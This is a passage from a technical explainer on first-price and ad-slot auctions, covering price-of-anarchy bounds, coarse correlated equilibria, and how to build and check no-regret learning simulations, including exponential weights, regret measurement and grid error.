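| Known | CCE, no overbidding | 0.81 | 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26 |
| Known | CCE | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 | 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26 |
| Random, independent | Bayes-Nash | 1 − 1/e² ≈ 0.865 | – |
| Random, correlated | Bayes-Nash | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 | – |

The bounds for random values describe the worst distributions, and many markets are safer. If all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is fully efficient. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, look for other favourable conditions in markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. They prove that if the second-highest value is always at least a share α of the expected highest value, the welfare ratio is at least

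$$\Bigl(1-\frac1e\Bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

With α = 0.5 the guarantee is 0.82. If strong rivals are usually but not always present, the guarantee depends on how many there are. When at least m bidders have values of 90% or more of the expected highest value in 90% of auctions, the guarantee stays at about 0.63 for m = 2 but rises to 0.74 for m = 4 and 0.84 for m = 16. Trivedi and colleagues prove these results for Bayes-Nash equilibria, so the guarantees do not automatically apply to a simulation whose bidders only have low regret.

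### The worst equilibrium of one auction

A researcher who studies a particular auction would rather know the range of outcomes for that instance than a bound over all instances. With known values and finitely many bids, a linear program gives the exact answer. Its variables are the probabilities D(**b**) of every combination **b** of the bidders' bids. To find the lowest revenue in any CCE, solve

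$$\min_{D}\;\sum_{\mathbf b}D(\mathbf b)\,\mathrm{Rev}(\mathbf b)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{\mathbf b}D(\mathbf b)\,\bigl[u_i(b',\mathbf b_{-i})-u_i(\mathbf b)\bigr]\le 0\quad\text{for every bidder } i \text{ and every fixed bid } b',$$

$$\sum_{\mathbf b}D(\mathbf b)=1,\qquad D(\mathbf b)\ge 0.$$

The first constraint is the CCE condition, and the others make D a probability distribution. Maximising revenue instead of minimising it gives the highest revenue, and minimising welfare gives the price of anarchy of the instance. Replacing the 0 on the right-hand side with a small positive number admits approximate equilibria, the kind a finite simulation produces. Ipsen and Skoulakis use a similar program for correlated equilibria, with a separate constraint for every bid that a bidder might replace.

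The program is easy for two bidders with 21 possible bids each. It has 21² = 441 variables and 42 constraints on deviations. With nine bidders it still has only 189 such constraints, but the number of variables grows to

$$21^9\approx 8\times10^{11}.$$

At eight bytes each, these probabilities alone would fill more than six terabytes. Researchers simulate instead because a simulation of nine exponential-weights bidders stores only 189 weights, one per bid for each bidder. But a run finds only one approximate CCE, which may not be the worst.

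Some auctions are easier to analyze than this count suggests. If all nine bidders have the same value and the rules treat them alike, only the number of bidders making each bid matters, which leaves about 10 million variables. At least one worst equilibrium also gives positive probability to at most 190 of the 8 × 10¹¹ combinations, because a linear program always has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints. Finding those combinations is hard, and some researchers search for bad equilibria heuristically instead.

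### How far random values narrow the range

Random values make the program much larger, because each bidder's strategy must now list a bid for every value it might have. For two bidders with 21 possible values and 21 possible bids, there are 21⁴² pairs of strategies, or about 3 × 10⁵⁵. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, by Mete Şeref Ahunbay and Martin Bichler, uses a smaller program. They assume that all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, so the Bayes-Nash equilibrium has a known formula. They then ask how far a Bayesian CCE can be from that equilibrium.

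Let f(v) be the probability of value v, β(v) the Bayes-Nash bid and σ(b | v) the probability that a bidder with value v bids b. The program maximises the average squared distance between the two sets of bids,

$$\sum_v f(v)\sum_b \sigma(b\mid v)\,\bigl(b-\beta(v)\bigr)^2,$$

subject to the condition that no bidder gains from a fixed bid at any of its values. If even the largest distance approaches zero as the grid of values and bids becomes finer, all no-regret learners who track their regret at each value must end up bidding close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium on average.

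To make the program small enough for a desktop computer, Ahunbay and Bichler replace the probabilities of strategy pairs with probabilities of the two bids given the two values. They also require that neither bidder's bids depend on the other's value. This leaves 21⁴, or about 194,000, variables. The smaller program admits some distributions that no mixture of strategies could produce, so it may overstate the largest distance. A distance that shrinks is therefore stronger evidence than one that does not.

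For two bidders, the results depend on the auction format:

- **All-pay auctions:** the largest distance shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where 1/n is the spacing of the grid, for every distribution of values they tried.
- **First-price auctions:** it shrank at about the same rate when the distribution function of values was concave, which means that higher values are never more likely than lower ones. It stayed clearly above zero for distributions far from concave, such as a narrow bell curve around a positive mean.

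The uniform distribution is on the boundary because its distribution function is a straight line. On a grid of 21 uniform values, with bids equal to half of each value, both bidders in the farthest Bayesian CCE bid 0 in one round out of 43 and make their Bayes-Nash bids in all the others. Under the looser single-bid condition, Zhang's revenue bound for the same two bidders was only 0.018. Tracking regret separately at each value therefore makes the possible outcomes far easier to predict.

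Ahunbay and Bichler also prove that the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only Bayesian CCE under certain conditions. All their theorems assume a strong form of symmetry, in which all bidders use the same strategy in any given round, though that strategy can change between rounds. The other conditions trade off restrictions on the shape of the strategies against restrictions on the distribution of values.

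| Shape of the strategies | All-pay auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing in value, differentiable, bounded, with a bid of 0 at value 0 | Unique | Unique |
| Weakly increasing, continuously differentiable, with bids at most a fixed multiple of value | Unique | Unique if the distribution function is strictly concave |
| Any shape on a discrete grid, with a bid of 0 at the lowest value | Close to Bayes-Nash on fine grids | Close to Bayes-Nash on fine grids if the distribution function is strongly concave |

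The first two rows are for continuous values and bids, and every row assumes a reasonably smooth distribution of values. Ahunbay and Bichler know of no learning algorithm that uses only strictly increasing strategies, so the concavity condition matters in practice for first-price auctions. Bell-shaped distributions violate it. The uniform distribution is concave but not strictly concave, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, though the numerical results suggest that the conclusion still holds.

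The symmetry condition is also demanding. Ahunbay and Bichler satisfy it with a form of self-play in which a single learner draws a strategy by exponential weights and computes its payoffs as if every rival used the same one. In most simulations, separate learners randomise independently and rarely choose the same strategy in the same round, so the theorems do not cover them. The numerical program does not require matching strategies, but it covers only two bidders and coarse grids.

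### Pooling at low prices

Concavity matters because it determines whether the Bayes-Nash bid is a profitable reply when everyone bids 0. Take two bidders whose values between 0 and 1 have the distribution function F(v) = vᵃ, which is strictly concave if a is below 1. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction, a bidder with value v bids

$$\beta(v)=\frac{a}{a+1}\,v.$$

If both bidders bid 0, each wins half the time and earns v/2 on average. A bidder that switched to its Bayes-Nash bid would always win and earn v/(a + 1), which is more than v/2 only if a is below 1. With a = 2, for example, the Bayes-Nash bid is 2v/3, so switching to it would reduce average profit from v/2 to v/3.

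A bid just above 0 would earn nearly v in such rounds. But a fixed bid applies in every round, including those in which the rival makes its Bayes-Nash bid, and a bid near 0 would lose almost all of those. Bidders can therefore pool at a low price in a small share of rounds, and compete as usual in the rest, without creating regret.

Ahunbay and Bichler give an exact example for a = 2. In 99.9% of rounds, both bidders make their Bayes-Nash bids. In the remaining 0.1%, bidders with values above about 0.22 bid 0, and those with lower values make the most profitable bid against such a rival. This outcome is a Bayesian CCE, so the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is not the only Bayesian CCE, but the difference hardly changes revenue.

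A second example shows that the loss can be large. Each of two bidders has a value of 1 or 1.2 with equal probability, independently of the other. Both ignore their values and always make the same random bid, whose distribution function is

$$H(b)=\min\left\{\frac{0.16}{1-b},\;\frac{0.32}{1.2-b},\;1\right\}.$$

The bids range from 0 to 0.88 and average 0.551. A bidder with value 1 earns about 0.224 on average, while the best fixed bid would earn at most 0.16. With value 1.2, it earns about 0.324, while the best fixed bid would earn at most 0.32. So neither bidder has any regret, even when regret is measured separately for each value.

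The item goes to a random bidder, so average welfare is 1.1. At least one bidder has the higher value three quarters of the time, so the best possible average is 1.15 and the welfare ratio is about 0.96. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value, and average revenue is 1.05. Compared with this equilibrium, the pooled bids reduce revenue by almost half but welfare by only about 4%.

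Ahunbay and Bichler show that the example still holds when each value is spread over a narrow interval and other values occur with a small probability, so it does not depend on there being only two possible values. They conclude that the no-regret property alone cannot rule out collusion between bidding algorithms in first-price auctions.

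## How a simulation is built and read

In theory, bidders without regret can reach a wide range of outcomes, so researchers run the learning rules to see which ones occur. Every run produces figures for revenue and welfare, but these describe an approximate equilibrium only if the bidders' regret is low. The figures also contain errors from sampling and from the choice of allowed bids.

### The procedure

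Elzayn and colleagues give pseudocode for simulating ad auctions. The same steps work for most formats in which each bidder has a modest number of possible bids:

1. Choose the auction format, including its rule for ties, and give each bidder a value.
2. Make a grid of allowed bids, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1.
3. Start one learner per bidder, with the same probability on every bid.
4. Draw a bid from each learner's probabilities and run the auction.
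5. For every bidder and every alternative bid, compute what the bidder would have earned if the others had bid as they did.
6. Use these payoffs to update each learner's probabilities.
7. Record the bids, the probabilities behind them, the winners and the payments. Return to step 4 until the planned number of rounds is complete.
8. Pick rounds at random from the record, and draw all the bids for each sample from the learners' probabilities in that round.
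9. Average revenue and welfare over the samples, and divide average welfare by the best possible welfare to get the realised welfare ratio.

When values come from a distribution, a researcher can draw a set of values, keep it fixed for a whole run, and repeat the run for many sets. This suits a market where the same advertisers meet repeatedly and their values are stable, and each run approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). If bidders' rivals and values keep changing, the researcher can instead draw new values in every round and keep a separate learner for each value a bidder may have. The run then approximates a Bayesian CCE.

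Step 5 takes most of the computing time. With M bidders and d alternative bids each, a round requires dM + 1 auctions, which is 181 for nine bidders with 20 alternatives. In a first-price auction for a single item, the program can skip the extra auctions because the highest rival bid determines the payoff from every alternative. In an auction of several ad slots, changing one bid can move many advertisers to different slots, so the program has to run the whole auction again for each alternative.

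### Exponential weights

Exponential weights is the most common learning rule in this work. Let $p_t(b)$ be the probability of bid b in round t, and $u_t(b)$ the payoff that b would have earned in that round. The update is

$$p_{t+1}(b)=\frac{p_t(b)\,e^{\eta u_t(b)}}{\sum_{b'}p_t(b')\,e^{\eta u_t(b')}},$$

where η, the learning rate, sets how strongly one round affects the next. If the learner starts with equal probabilities, the probability of a bid is always proportional to e raised to η times the total that the bid would have earned so far.

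Suppose a bidder with value 1 can bid 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in a first-price auction. Its rival bids 0.25, each bidder wins a tie half the time, and the learning rate is 1.

| Bid | Payoff | e^payoff | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.455 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.284 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

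The new probabilities are the entries in the third column divided by their sum, 5.388. The update does not depend on the bidder's own bid in that round. If the rival bids 0.5 in the next round, the four payoffs are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the probabilities become about 0.16, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.27.

A learning rate of 1 makes the example easy to follow but is too high for most simulations. To see why, let $\Phi_t$ be the sum over all K bids of e raised to η times each bid's total payoff before round t. This sum starts at K. Each round multiplies it by

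$$\sum_b p_t(b)\,e^{\eta u_t(b)}\;\le\;1+\eta\bar u_t+\eta^2\;\le\;e^{\eta\bar u_t+\eta^2},$$

where $\bar u_t$ is the learner's expected payoff in the round. The first inequality holds for payoffs between 0 and 1 and η at most 1, because $e^x\le 1+x+x^2$ for x up to 1. After T rounds the sum is therefore at most $K\exp(\eta\sum_t\bar u_t+\eta^2T)$. It is also at least as large as the term for the best fixed bid alone. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

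$$\max_b\frac1T\sum_t u_t(b)-\frac1T\sum_t\bar u_t\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta T}+\eta .$$

The first term on the right reflects the rounds a learner needs to find out which bids are good, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second term reflects overreaction to single rounds. The two are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$, where average expected regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}},\qquad\text{so regret of at most }\varepsilon\text{ requires}\qquad T=\frac{4\ln K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

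rounds. With 21 bids and 1,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.055 and the bound is 0.11. A rate of 0.01 raises the bound to 0.31, and a rate of 0.5 raises it to 0.51.

| Target regret per round | Rounds with 21 bids | Rounds with 201 bids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 4,900 | 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 122,000 | 212,000 |

Ten times as many bids require only about 74% more rounds, though each round also takes ten times as many auctions. Halving the regret target ε, by contrast, quadruples the number of rounds. With nine bidders and 20 alternatives each, a target of 0.05 requires nearly 900,000 auctions for one set of values and nearly 180 million for 200 sets.

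These figures assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (2024) states the bound for payoffs between 0 and any B, with regret growing in proportion to B. For example, a bidder with a value of 1 who may bid up to 2 can lose as much as 1 in a round. This doubles the range of its payoffs, so reaching the same target takes four times as many rounds.

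If a bidder's value changes from round to round and each possible value has its own learner, a learner plays only when its value comes up. With m equally likely values, a run must be about m times as long to give every learner the same guarantee as in a run with a fixed value.

### What the bidders observe

In step 5, every learner sees the payoff of every bid it could have made, which is called full feedback. Real bidders often see less. Under bandit feedback, a bidder sees only the payoff of the bid it made and has to estimate the payoffs of its other possible bids.

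Exp3, the standard bandit version of exponential weights, works with losses, such as 1 minus the payoff. It divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that bid and records zero for all other bids. Suppose a bid would lose the auction, giving a loss of 1, and the bidder chooses it with probability 0.1. Exp3 then records a loss of 10 for that bid in a tenth of such rounds and 0 in the rest, which gives the correct average of 1. However, the estimates are very noisy, which slows learning.

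Many auctions fall between these two cases. If a first-price auction announces only the winning bid, a loser can work out what almost any other bid would have earned. The winner knows that higher bids would also have won, but not how much lower it could have bid and still won.

Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning from Partially Observed Data in Repeated Auctions*, adapt Exp3 to electricity markets, where suppliers offer power and the operator announces a market price. A supplier that sells nothing can tell from the price which of its other offers would have failed too. If those offers have a combined probability of 0.5, the algorithm can enter a loss of 2 for each of them in half the rounds, instead of 10 in a tenth. Average regret is then at most

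$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{\alpha T}},$$

where α measures how much the bidder observes, from 1 for bandit feedback to K for full feedback. With 21 bids, bandit learners therefore need 21 times as many rounds as learners with full feedback to get the same guarantee.

Karaca and colleagues simulated three suppliers with 15 possible offers each for 600 rounds, and averaged the results over 50 runs. One supplier sold nothing in 183 rounds with Exp3, in 131 with the adapted rule and in 98 with full feedback. In a simulation based on the Swiss market for reserve power, the suppliers' total production cost was 1.4% higher with Exp3 than under honest bidding, 0.8% higher with the adapted rule and 0.75% higher with full feedback. Inefficiency after a few hundred rounds of bandit learning may therefore be partly due to unfinished learning.

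A simulator has all the bids, so it can always give bidders full feedback. This is the quicker way to approximate an equilibrium, but limited feedback better models bidders who see only their own results, as long as the run is long enough for their regret to become small.

### Checking regret in the log

The bound covers the worst rivals a learner could face, and actual regret is often much lower. Researchers can measure it by keeping, for every bidder, a running total of what each fixed bid would have earned. Step 5 already computes these payoffs, so the check needs almost no extra computation.

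In the worked example, the four totals after two rounds are 0, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5. Suppose the bidder bid 0.5 and then 0.25. It earned 0.5 in the first round and nothing in the second, while always bidding 0.5 would have earned 0.75. Its regret is (0.75 − 0.5)/2 = 0.125 per round.

Whatever rule the researcher used to stop the run, the logged bids form an ε-approximate CCE on the grid, where ε is the largest regret of any bidder. The pseudocode of Elzayn and colleagues includes a test of this regret and runs another 1,000 rounds of learning if it is too high. A researcher who discards the early rounds should measure regret only over the rounds that remain. Regret can be low over a whole run but high in its second half, if the bidder did better than any fixed bid in the first half. If values are random, the researcher should check regret separately for each value.

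Measured regret is reliable only if the search covers every alternative bid. An incomplete search may miss the best one, so it can understate regret but never overstate it. Checking 21 bids for one item is easy, but there are about 17 trillion combinations to check when a bidder bids separately on ten items with 21 possible bids on each.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. It studies auctions whose rules are set by neural networks trained to earn high revenue while giving bidders little reason to misreport their values. Regret here is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. Researchers usually estimate it by starting from random misreports and improving each one in small steps.

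For one such network, ALGnet, with three bidders and ten items, a search of 100 steps from each of 300 starting points found a gain of 0.00014. With 2,000 steps, the search found a gain of 0.00467, about 33 times as high. You et al. then searched each item separately and used the results as starting points for a joint search. For another network, RegretFormer, this raised the estimated gain from 0.005 to 0.366.

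Their work also suggests a way to test a search with little computation: change the report for one item at a time, which gives a lower limit on regret. For ALGnet this limit was 0.00217, but the search with the original settings had found a regret of only 0.00156, so it had missed even some single-item misreports.

### Why rounds must be sampled jointly

Step 8 draws all the bids in a sample from the same round, because averaging each bidder's probabilities over the whole run and then drawing the bids independently can give the wrong revenue.

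In the earlier example with four equally likely pairs of identical bids, joint sampling gives the correct average revenue of about 0.46. If the two bids come from independent draws, the higher one is 0.73 in 7 of 16 cases, 0.64 in 5, 0.46 in 3 and 0 in 1. Average revenue is then

$$\frac{7(0.73)+5(0.64)+3(0.46)+1(0)}{16}\approx0.61 .$$

Independent sampling overstates revenue by about a third. The sampled bids also no longer form an equilibrium. Each bidder's average profit falls from 0.271 to 0.197, but a fixed bid just above 0.73 still earns 0.27 because the rival makes each bid as often as before. Two bidders who have no regret therefore appear to have a regret of 0.07 each.

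Such correlation also occurs in real runs. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated first-price auctions for two ad slots between two exponential-weights bidders with equal values, the bids kept moving but stayed almost identical throughout.

Sampling from the stored probabilities and using the learners' actual bids are both valid. *Beyond Time-Average Convergence* (2021) states the link between regret and approximate CCE in terms of the probabilities. Using realised bids adds some random error, which shrinks as the run gets longer. Ipsen and Skoulakis prove a version of their revenue guarantee for realised bids that holds with probability 1 − δ. This version multiplies the required number of rounds by a factor that grows only logarithmically in n/δ, where n is the number of bidders.

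Separately averaged strategies can still be useful if a researcher tests them together as a new set. Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* for ascending auctions in which bidders pay each round to stay in. They trained bidders by regret minimisation, averaged each bidder's strategy and computed exactly how much any bidder could gain by switching to its best reply. All 150 sets of strategies passed, and the largest gain was 0.00025.

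Bidders could pass without having learned the predicted strategies. In nine of the 150 cases, the probability of staying in differed from the prediction by more than 0.05, and by as much as 0.12. The bidders were nearly indifferent in many of these situations, and some rarely arose, so behaving differently reduced their payoffs only slightly. Revenue was within 0.0011 of the prediction in every case.

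### Grid and sampling error

The regret check compares only bids on the grid, but a real bidder could bid between grid points. In a first-price auction for one item, allowing those bids adds at most one grid step to regret. If all rivals bid on the grid, a bid between two grid points wins exactly when every rival bid is at or below the lower point. The upper point wins in those cases too and costs less than one step more. A record with regret ε on a grid with steps of 0.05 is therefore an approximate CCE with error at most ε + 0.05 when any bid is possible.

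The grid can also create new equilibria. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and bids rise in steps of 0.05. If both bid 0.90, each wins half the time and earns 0.05 on average. Raising the bid to 0.95 would also earn 0.05, so neither gains by switching. Revenue in this Nash equilibrium is 0.90, compared with 1 if bids were continuous.

A finer grid reduces this error but can slow learning. Ipsen and Skoulakis tested steps of 1/10, 1/30 and 1/50 with learners that minimise swap regret. The finer grids eventually produced more revenue but took longer to do so. With steps of 1/k, the k that maximises their revenue guarantee grows as the seventh root of the number of rounds, so a run must be 128 times as long before half the step size gives the best guarantee. Learning was faster in the experiments than the guarantee requires, so the best grid in practice is probably finer than the one that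 maximises the guarantee.

Sampling adds two further errors, one of which comes from averaging over only some of the rounds in the log. In the four-pair example, the standard deviation of revenue across rounds is 0.28, so an average over 200 sampled rounds has a standard error of 0.02. Averaging over every round removes this error.

The other error comes from the draws of values and doesn't shrink with longer runs. Suppose two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and every run ends with revenue equal to the lower value. Revenue then varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.24, so average revenue over 200 draws has a standard error of 0.017. Elzayn and colleagues warn that their results may need more draws, particularly when bidders' values are correlated.

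Comparisons between two auction formats are more precise if both use the same draws, because much of the variation cancels out. Nelson and colleagues use a similar method with random seeds, the numbers that determine all the chance events in a run. For each seed, they subtract one rule's revenue from another's, and they report the standard error of the differences. In one auction, the best of 625 payment rules earned 0.0180 more than making no payments, with a standard error of 0.0001. That error reflects only chance in training, and Nelson and colleagues note that it doesn't cover variation between auctions.

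Researchers must also decide how to combine welfare ratios from different draws. Suppose the optimal welfare is 10 in one draw and 1 in another, and the bidders achieve 10 and 0.5. Dividing average welfare by the average optimum gives 10.5/11 ≈ 0.95, whereas averaging the two ratios gives 0.75. Elzayn and colleagues use the ratio of averages, which matches the usual definition of the price of anarchy for random values and gives more weight to auctions with more at stake. If a paper instead divides the optimum by the achieved welfare, the ratio of averages still converts back to 0.95, but the individual ratios become 1 and 2, and their average of 1.5 converts back to 0.67 instead of 0.75.

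### What a run can establish

A low welfare ratio is informative only if regret is also low. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.1, and both start with equal probability on every bid in the same grid. Each wins half the time, so the welfare ratio starts at 0.55. This is below 0.63, the minimum guaranteed in every CCE of a first-price auction, but only because the bidders haven't learned yet. If the ratio stays below 0.63 by more than the measured regret and grid error can explain, the program probably contains a mistake.

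A run with low regret and a low ratio proves that a bad approximate equilibrium exists, because the run's record is one. The worst exact CCE may have a higher ratio. How much difference small regret can make is partly an open question. For swap regret of ε, Ipsen and Skoulakis's bound allows a revenue loss proportional to εk². In the worst example they found, the loss is proportional only to ε, and they conjecture that this is the true rate.

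A high ratio does not rule out bad equilibria, because the learners may not have reached them. Kolumbus and Nisan explain that every CCE has some regret-minimising algorithms that converge to it. The bidders can follow a fixed schedule of bids that reproduces the equilibrium, and switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule if anyone deviates. Two such programs could play the four pairs of bids forever and pay the seller 0.46 per round. Exponential-weights bidders with the same values end up paying close to 1, so a researcher who ran only exponential weights would never see the low-revenue equilibrium.

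The same reasoning applies to revenue. Revenue in the worst approximate equilibrium is at most the lowest revenue observed in any low-regret run, and revenue in the best is at least the highest.

Restarting with new random seeds or different initial probabilities can reveal outcomes that a single run misses. If 100 independent runs all end with a ratio above 0.9, a researcher can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such runs would end at or below 0.9. This conclusion applies to one learning rule and one way of starting it, and more restarts cannot turn it into a bound on all equilibria.

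Other learning rules can reach different equilibria, and some reach low regret sooner. Optimistic Hedge is a version of exponential weights that counts the latest round twice. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) proves that if every bidder uses it, the distance from a CCE falls roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. Reducing regret tenfold then takes about ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) proves a rate of log T/T for a broader family of rules, again only if all bidders use them. Rules that minimise swap regret are a poor way to look for the low-revenue CCE of a first-price auction.

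Varying the learning rate is a further test. At a very high rate, exponential weights almost always chooses the bid with the highest total past payoff, so its bids can jump whenever the leading bid changes. At a very low rate, the bid probabilities may still be close to their starting values when the run ends. If revenue changes with the learning rate even though regret is low at every setting, the auction has several approximate equilibria, and its rules alone do not determine what the seller earns.

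## Simulated ad-slot auctions

Two studies by researchers at advertising companies apply this method to ad auctions. Elzayn and colleagues compare four ways of assigning and pricing the slots in a social media feed, using bidder values taken from real bids. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi, 2023) models a shopping site where advertisers know little about their rivals or the searches they are bidding on. How the auction formats ranked by revenue depended on the data in the first study and on the bidders' learning rule in the second.

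### Ad types and discount curves

In the standard model of GSP, every advertiser loses the same share of its clicks when its ad moves down one slot. Schrijvers (2021), in *Challenges in Online Ad Marketplaces*, explains why this does not suit a feed such as Facebook's, which mixes text, images and video. Some advertisers there pay for clicks and others for video views, and the chances of a click and of a view fall at different rates down the feed.

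Elzayn and colleagues give every ad a publicly known type with a discount curve, which lists the fraction of the ad's value that remains in each slot. Suppose ad A has the curve (1, 0.37) and ad B the curve (1, 0.85), so the second slot is worth 37% of the first to A and 85% to B. If A's value is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, putting B on top yields a total value of 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.985. Putting A on top yields 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 1.18, even though A has the lower value, because B loses less by moving down than A would.

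The study crosses two allocation rules with two pricing rules:

- **Greedy allocation** fills the slots from the top and gives each one to the remaining ad with the highest discounted bid. With honest bids it would put B on top in the example.
- **Optimal allocation** picks the assignment with the highest total of discounted bids. It would put A on top, but it takes longer to compute, which matters in a long feed.
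- **GSP pricing** charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept its slot.
- **VCG pricing** charges each winner the loss it causes the others, under whichever allocation rule is in use.

Only optimal allocation with VCG pricing makes honest bidding optimal. The other three formats require some account of how bidders respond.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

Elzayn and colleagues first bound the price of anarchy of those three formats, assuming that nobody overbids. For greedy allocation, they reuse the half-value bid and semi-smoothness argument behind GSP's guarantee of 1/4, and they get 1/4 again under both pricing rules. They also construct bad equilibria that limit how much the guarantees could improve.

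| Format | Guaranteed welfare ratio | Ratio in the worst example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, GSP | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Greedy, VCG | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Optimal, GSP | Depends on the instance | 0.75 |

In the example for greedy GSP, bidder A's ad is worth 0.99 in the top slot and nothing in the second, while bidder B's is worth 1 in either slot. If A bids 0 and B bids 1, B gets the top slot for free and A gets nothing. A would have to pay 1 to win the top slot, so neither bidder gains by changing its bid, and welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.99. This equilibrium is fragile, because if A bid even 0.01, B would do better to lower its bid and take the second slot for free.

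Optimal allocation can also reduce welfare, because it maximises the total of the bids, not of the values. Suppose the top slot is worth 1 to B and 0.25 to A, while the second slot is worth half as much to B and nothing to A. Both bid 0.25. The auction gives A the top slot at a price of 0.125 and B the second slot for free. Taking the top slot would cost B 0.5 and leave it no better off. Welfare is 0.75, while the reverse order would give 1.

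For optimal allocation with GSP pricing, the guaranteed ratio is

$$\frac{1}{2+2(n-1)\,\delta^{\max}/\delta^{\min}},$$

where n is the number of bidders, δ^max the largest discount factor in the top slot and δ^min the smallest in the last slot. With four bidders, four slots and a δ^min of one eighth, this is only 1/50. The proof also assumes a slot for every bidder, so it guarantees nothing when bidders outnumber slots. Elzayn and colleagues consider the bound much too pessimistic.

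### Two bidders on paper

The study then solves the case of two slots and two bidders, A and B, whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let δ_A and δ_B be the shares of value that remain in the second slot, with δ_A below δ_B, and let

$$\Delta=\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A}.$$

Under GSP pricing, each bidder bids its value times 1 − δ, which is what it would lose by moving from the first slot to the second. Greedy allocation with VCG pricing leads A to bid v_A/Δ, which is above its value, and B to bid Δv_B. Expected revenue takes one of two values:

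$$R_{\text{high}}=\frac{(1-\delta_B)(3-\Delta)}{6},\qquad R_{\text{low}}=\frac{(1-\delta_B)\,\Delta\,(3+\Delta-2\Delta^2)}{6}.$$

The table gives the results for δ_A = 0.37 and δ_B = 0.85, the factors in the study's first simulation.

| Format | A's bid | B's bid | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, GSP | 0.63 v_A | 0.15 v_B | 0.069 |
| Optimal, VCG | v_A | v_B | 0.069 |
| Greedy, VCG | 4.2 v_A | 0.24 v_B | 0.019 |
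| Optimal, GSP | 0.63 v_A | 0.15 v_B | 0.019 |

GSP pricing thus earns more with greedy allocation than with optimal allocation. Suppose A and B both have a value of 0.8, so A bids 0.504 and B bids 0.12. Both rules give A the top slot. Under greedy allocation, A must match B's bid to win that slot, so it pays 0.12. Under optimal allocation, A needs only 0.24 times B's bid, so it pays about 0.029. B has already lowered its bid because the second slot is worth almost as much to it, and the optimal rule then discounts that bid again for the same reason.

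The double discount also puts A on top too often, but this reduces welfare only slightly. Integrating over both values gives a welfare ratio of about 0.996 for the two low-revenue formats and 1 for the others. The choice of format can change revenue by 73% but changes welfare by less than 0.5%.

These formulas no longer hold with a third bidder. When two bidders share one ad type and a third has another, there is generally no equilibrium in which every bidder bids a fixed fraction of its value, so Elzayn and colleagues use simulation instead.

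### Recovering the theoretical bids

The study's first experiment checks the method against the two-bidder solution. Each bidder has 11 possible values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and uses a separate exponential-weights learner for each value. The run lasts 500,000 rounds, or about 45,000 for each value. For the first 10,367 rounds, the learners bid at random while updating their weights. The study reports that average bids after this random phase came very close to the theoretical bids in all four formats.

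This test is easier than it looks because, in all four formats, a bidder's bid decides which slot it gets but not the price of that slot. Under greedy GSP, for example, A can get the top slot by paying B's bid or the second slot for free. A prefers the top slot exactly when B's bid is below 0.63v_A, so bidding 0.63v_A is best whatever B bids. The same reasoning gives each bidder a dominant bid in the other three formats. The experiment therefore shows that the learners can find a dominant bid, as they would in a second-price auction, but not that they can find an equilibrium in which the best bid depends on how rivals bid.

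The random phase probably helps because many bids are equally good at the equilibrium. B never bids above 0.15 there, so A, whose value is 0.5, wins the top slot with any higher bid and has no reason to prefer 0.315. When B bids at random over a wider range, 0.315 earns more than other bids. Zhe Feng and co-authors had proved that a long enough random phase leads learners to particular equilibria in several auctions, and Elzayn and colleagues adopted the idea from them.

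One of the reported matches conflicts with the bid grid in the paper's appendix. The predicted bid for A under greedy VCG is 4.2 times its value, but the grid stops at twice the value, so A could not have made that bid. The effect on revenue would be small, because B's bids stay below 0.24 and A can still outbid them whenever its value is at least 0.12.

### Nine bidders with values from real bids

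The second and third experiments have nine bidders and four slots. Each bidder values each slot after the first at a constant fraction of the one before. This fraction ranges from 0.9 for two bidders to 0.5 for one, so the fourth slot is worth 73% as much as the first to those two bidders and 12.5% as much to the one with the lowest fraction.

The values come from one day of mobile ad bids on a large online platform. For the second experiment, Elzayn and colleagues picked ten advertisers at random, collected 100,000 of their bids and rescaled each advertiser's bids to lie between 0 and 1. They drew the nine values independently. For the third experiment, they sampled 100,000 whole auctions, rescaled each one separately and used bids from the same auction together, which preserves the correlation between rivals' values.

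For each of 200 sets of values and each of the four formats, nine new exponential-weights learners played 100 rounds. Each learner could choose among 21 bids, from 0 to its own value. The program then estimated welfare and revenue from 200 samples of the record of play.

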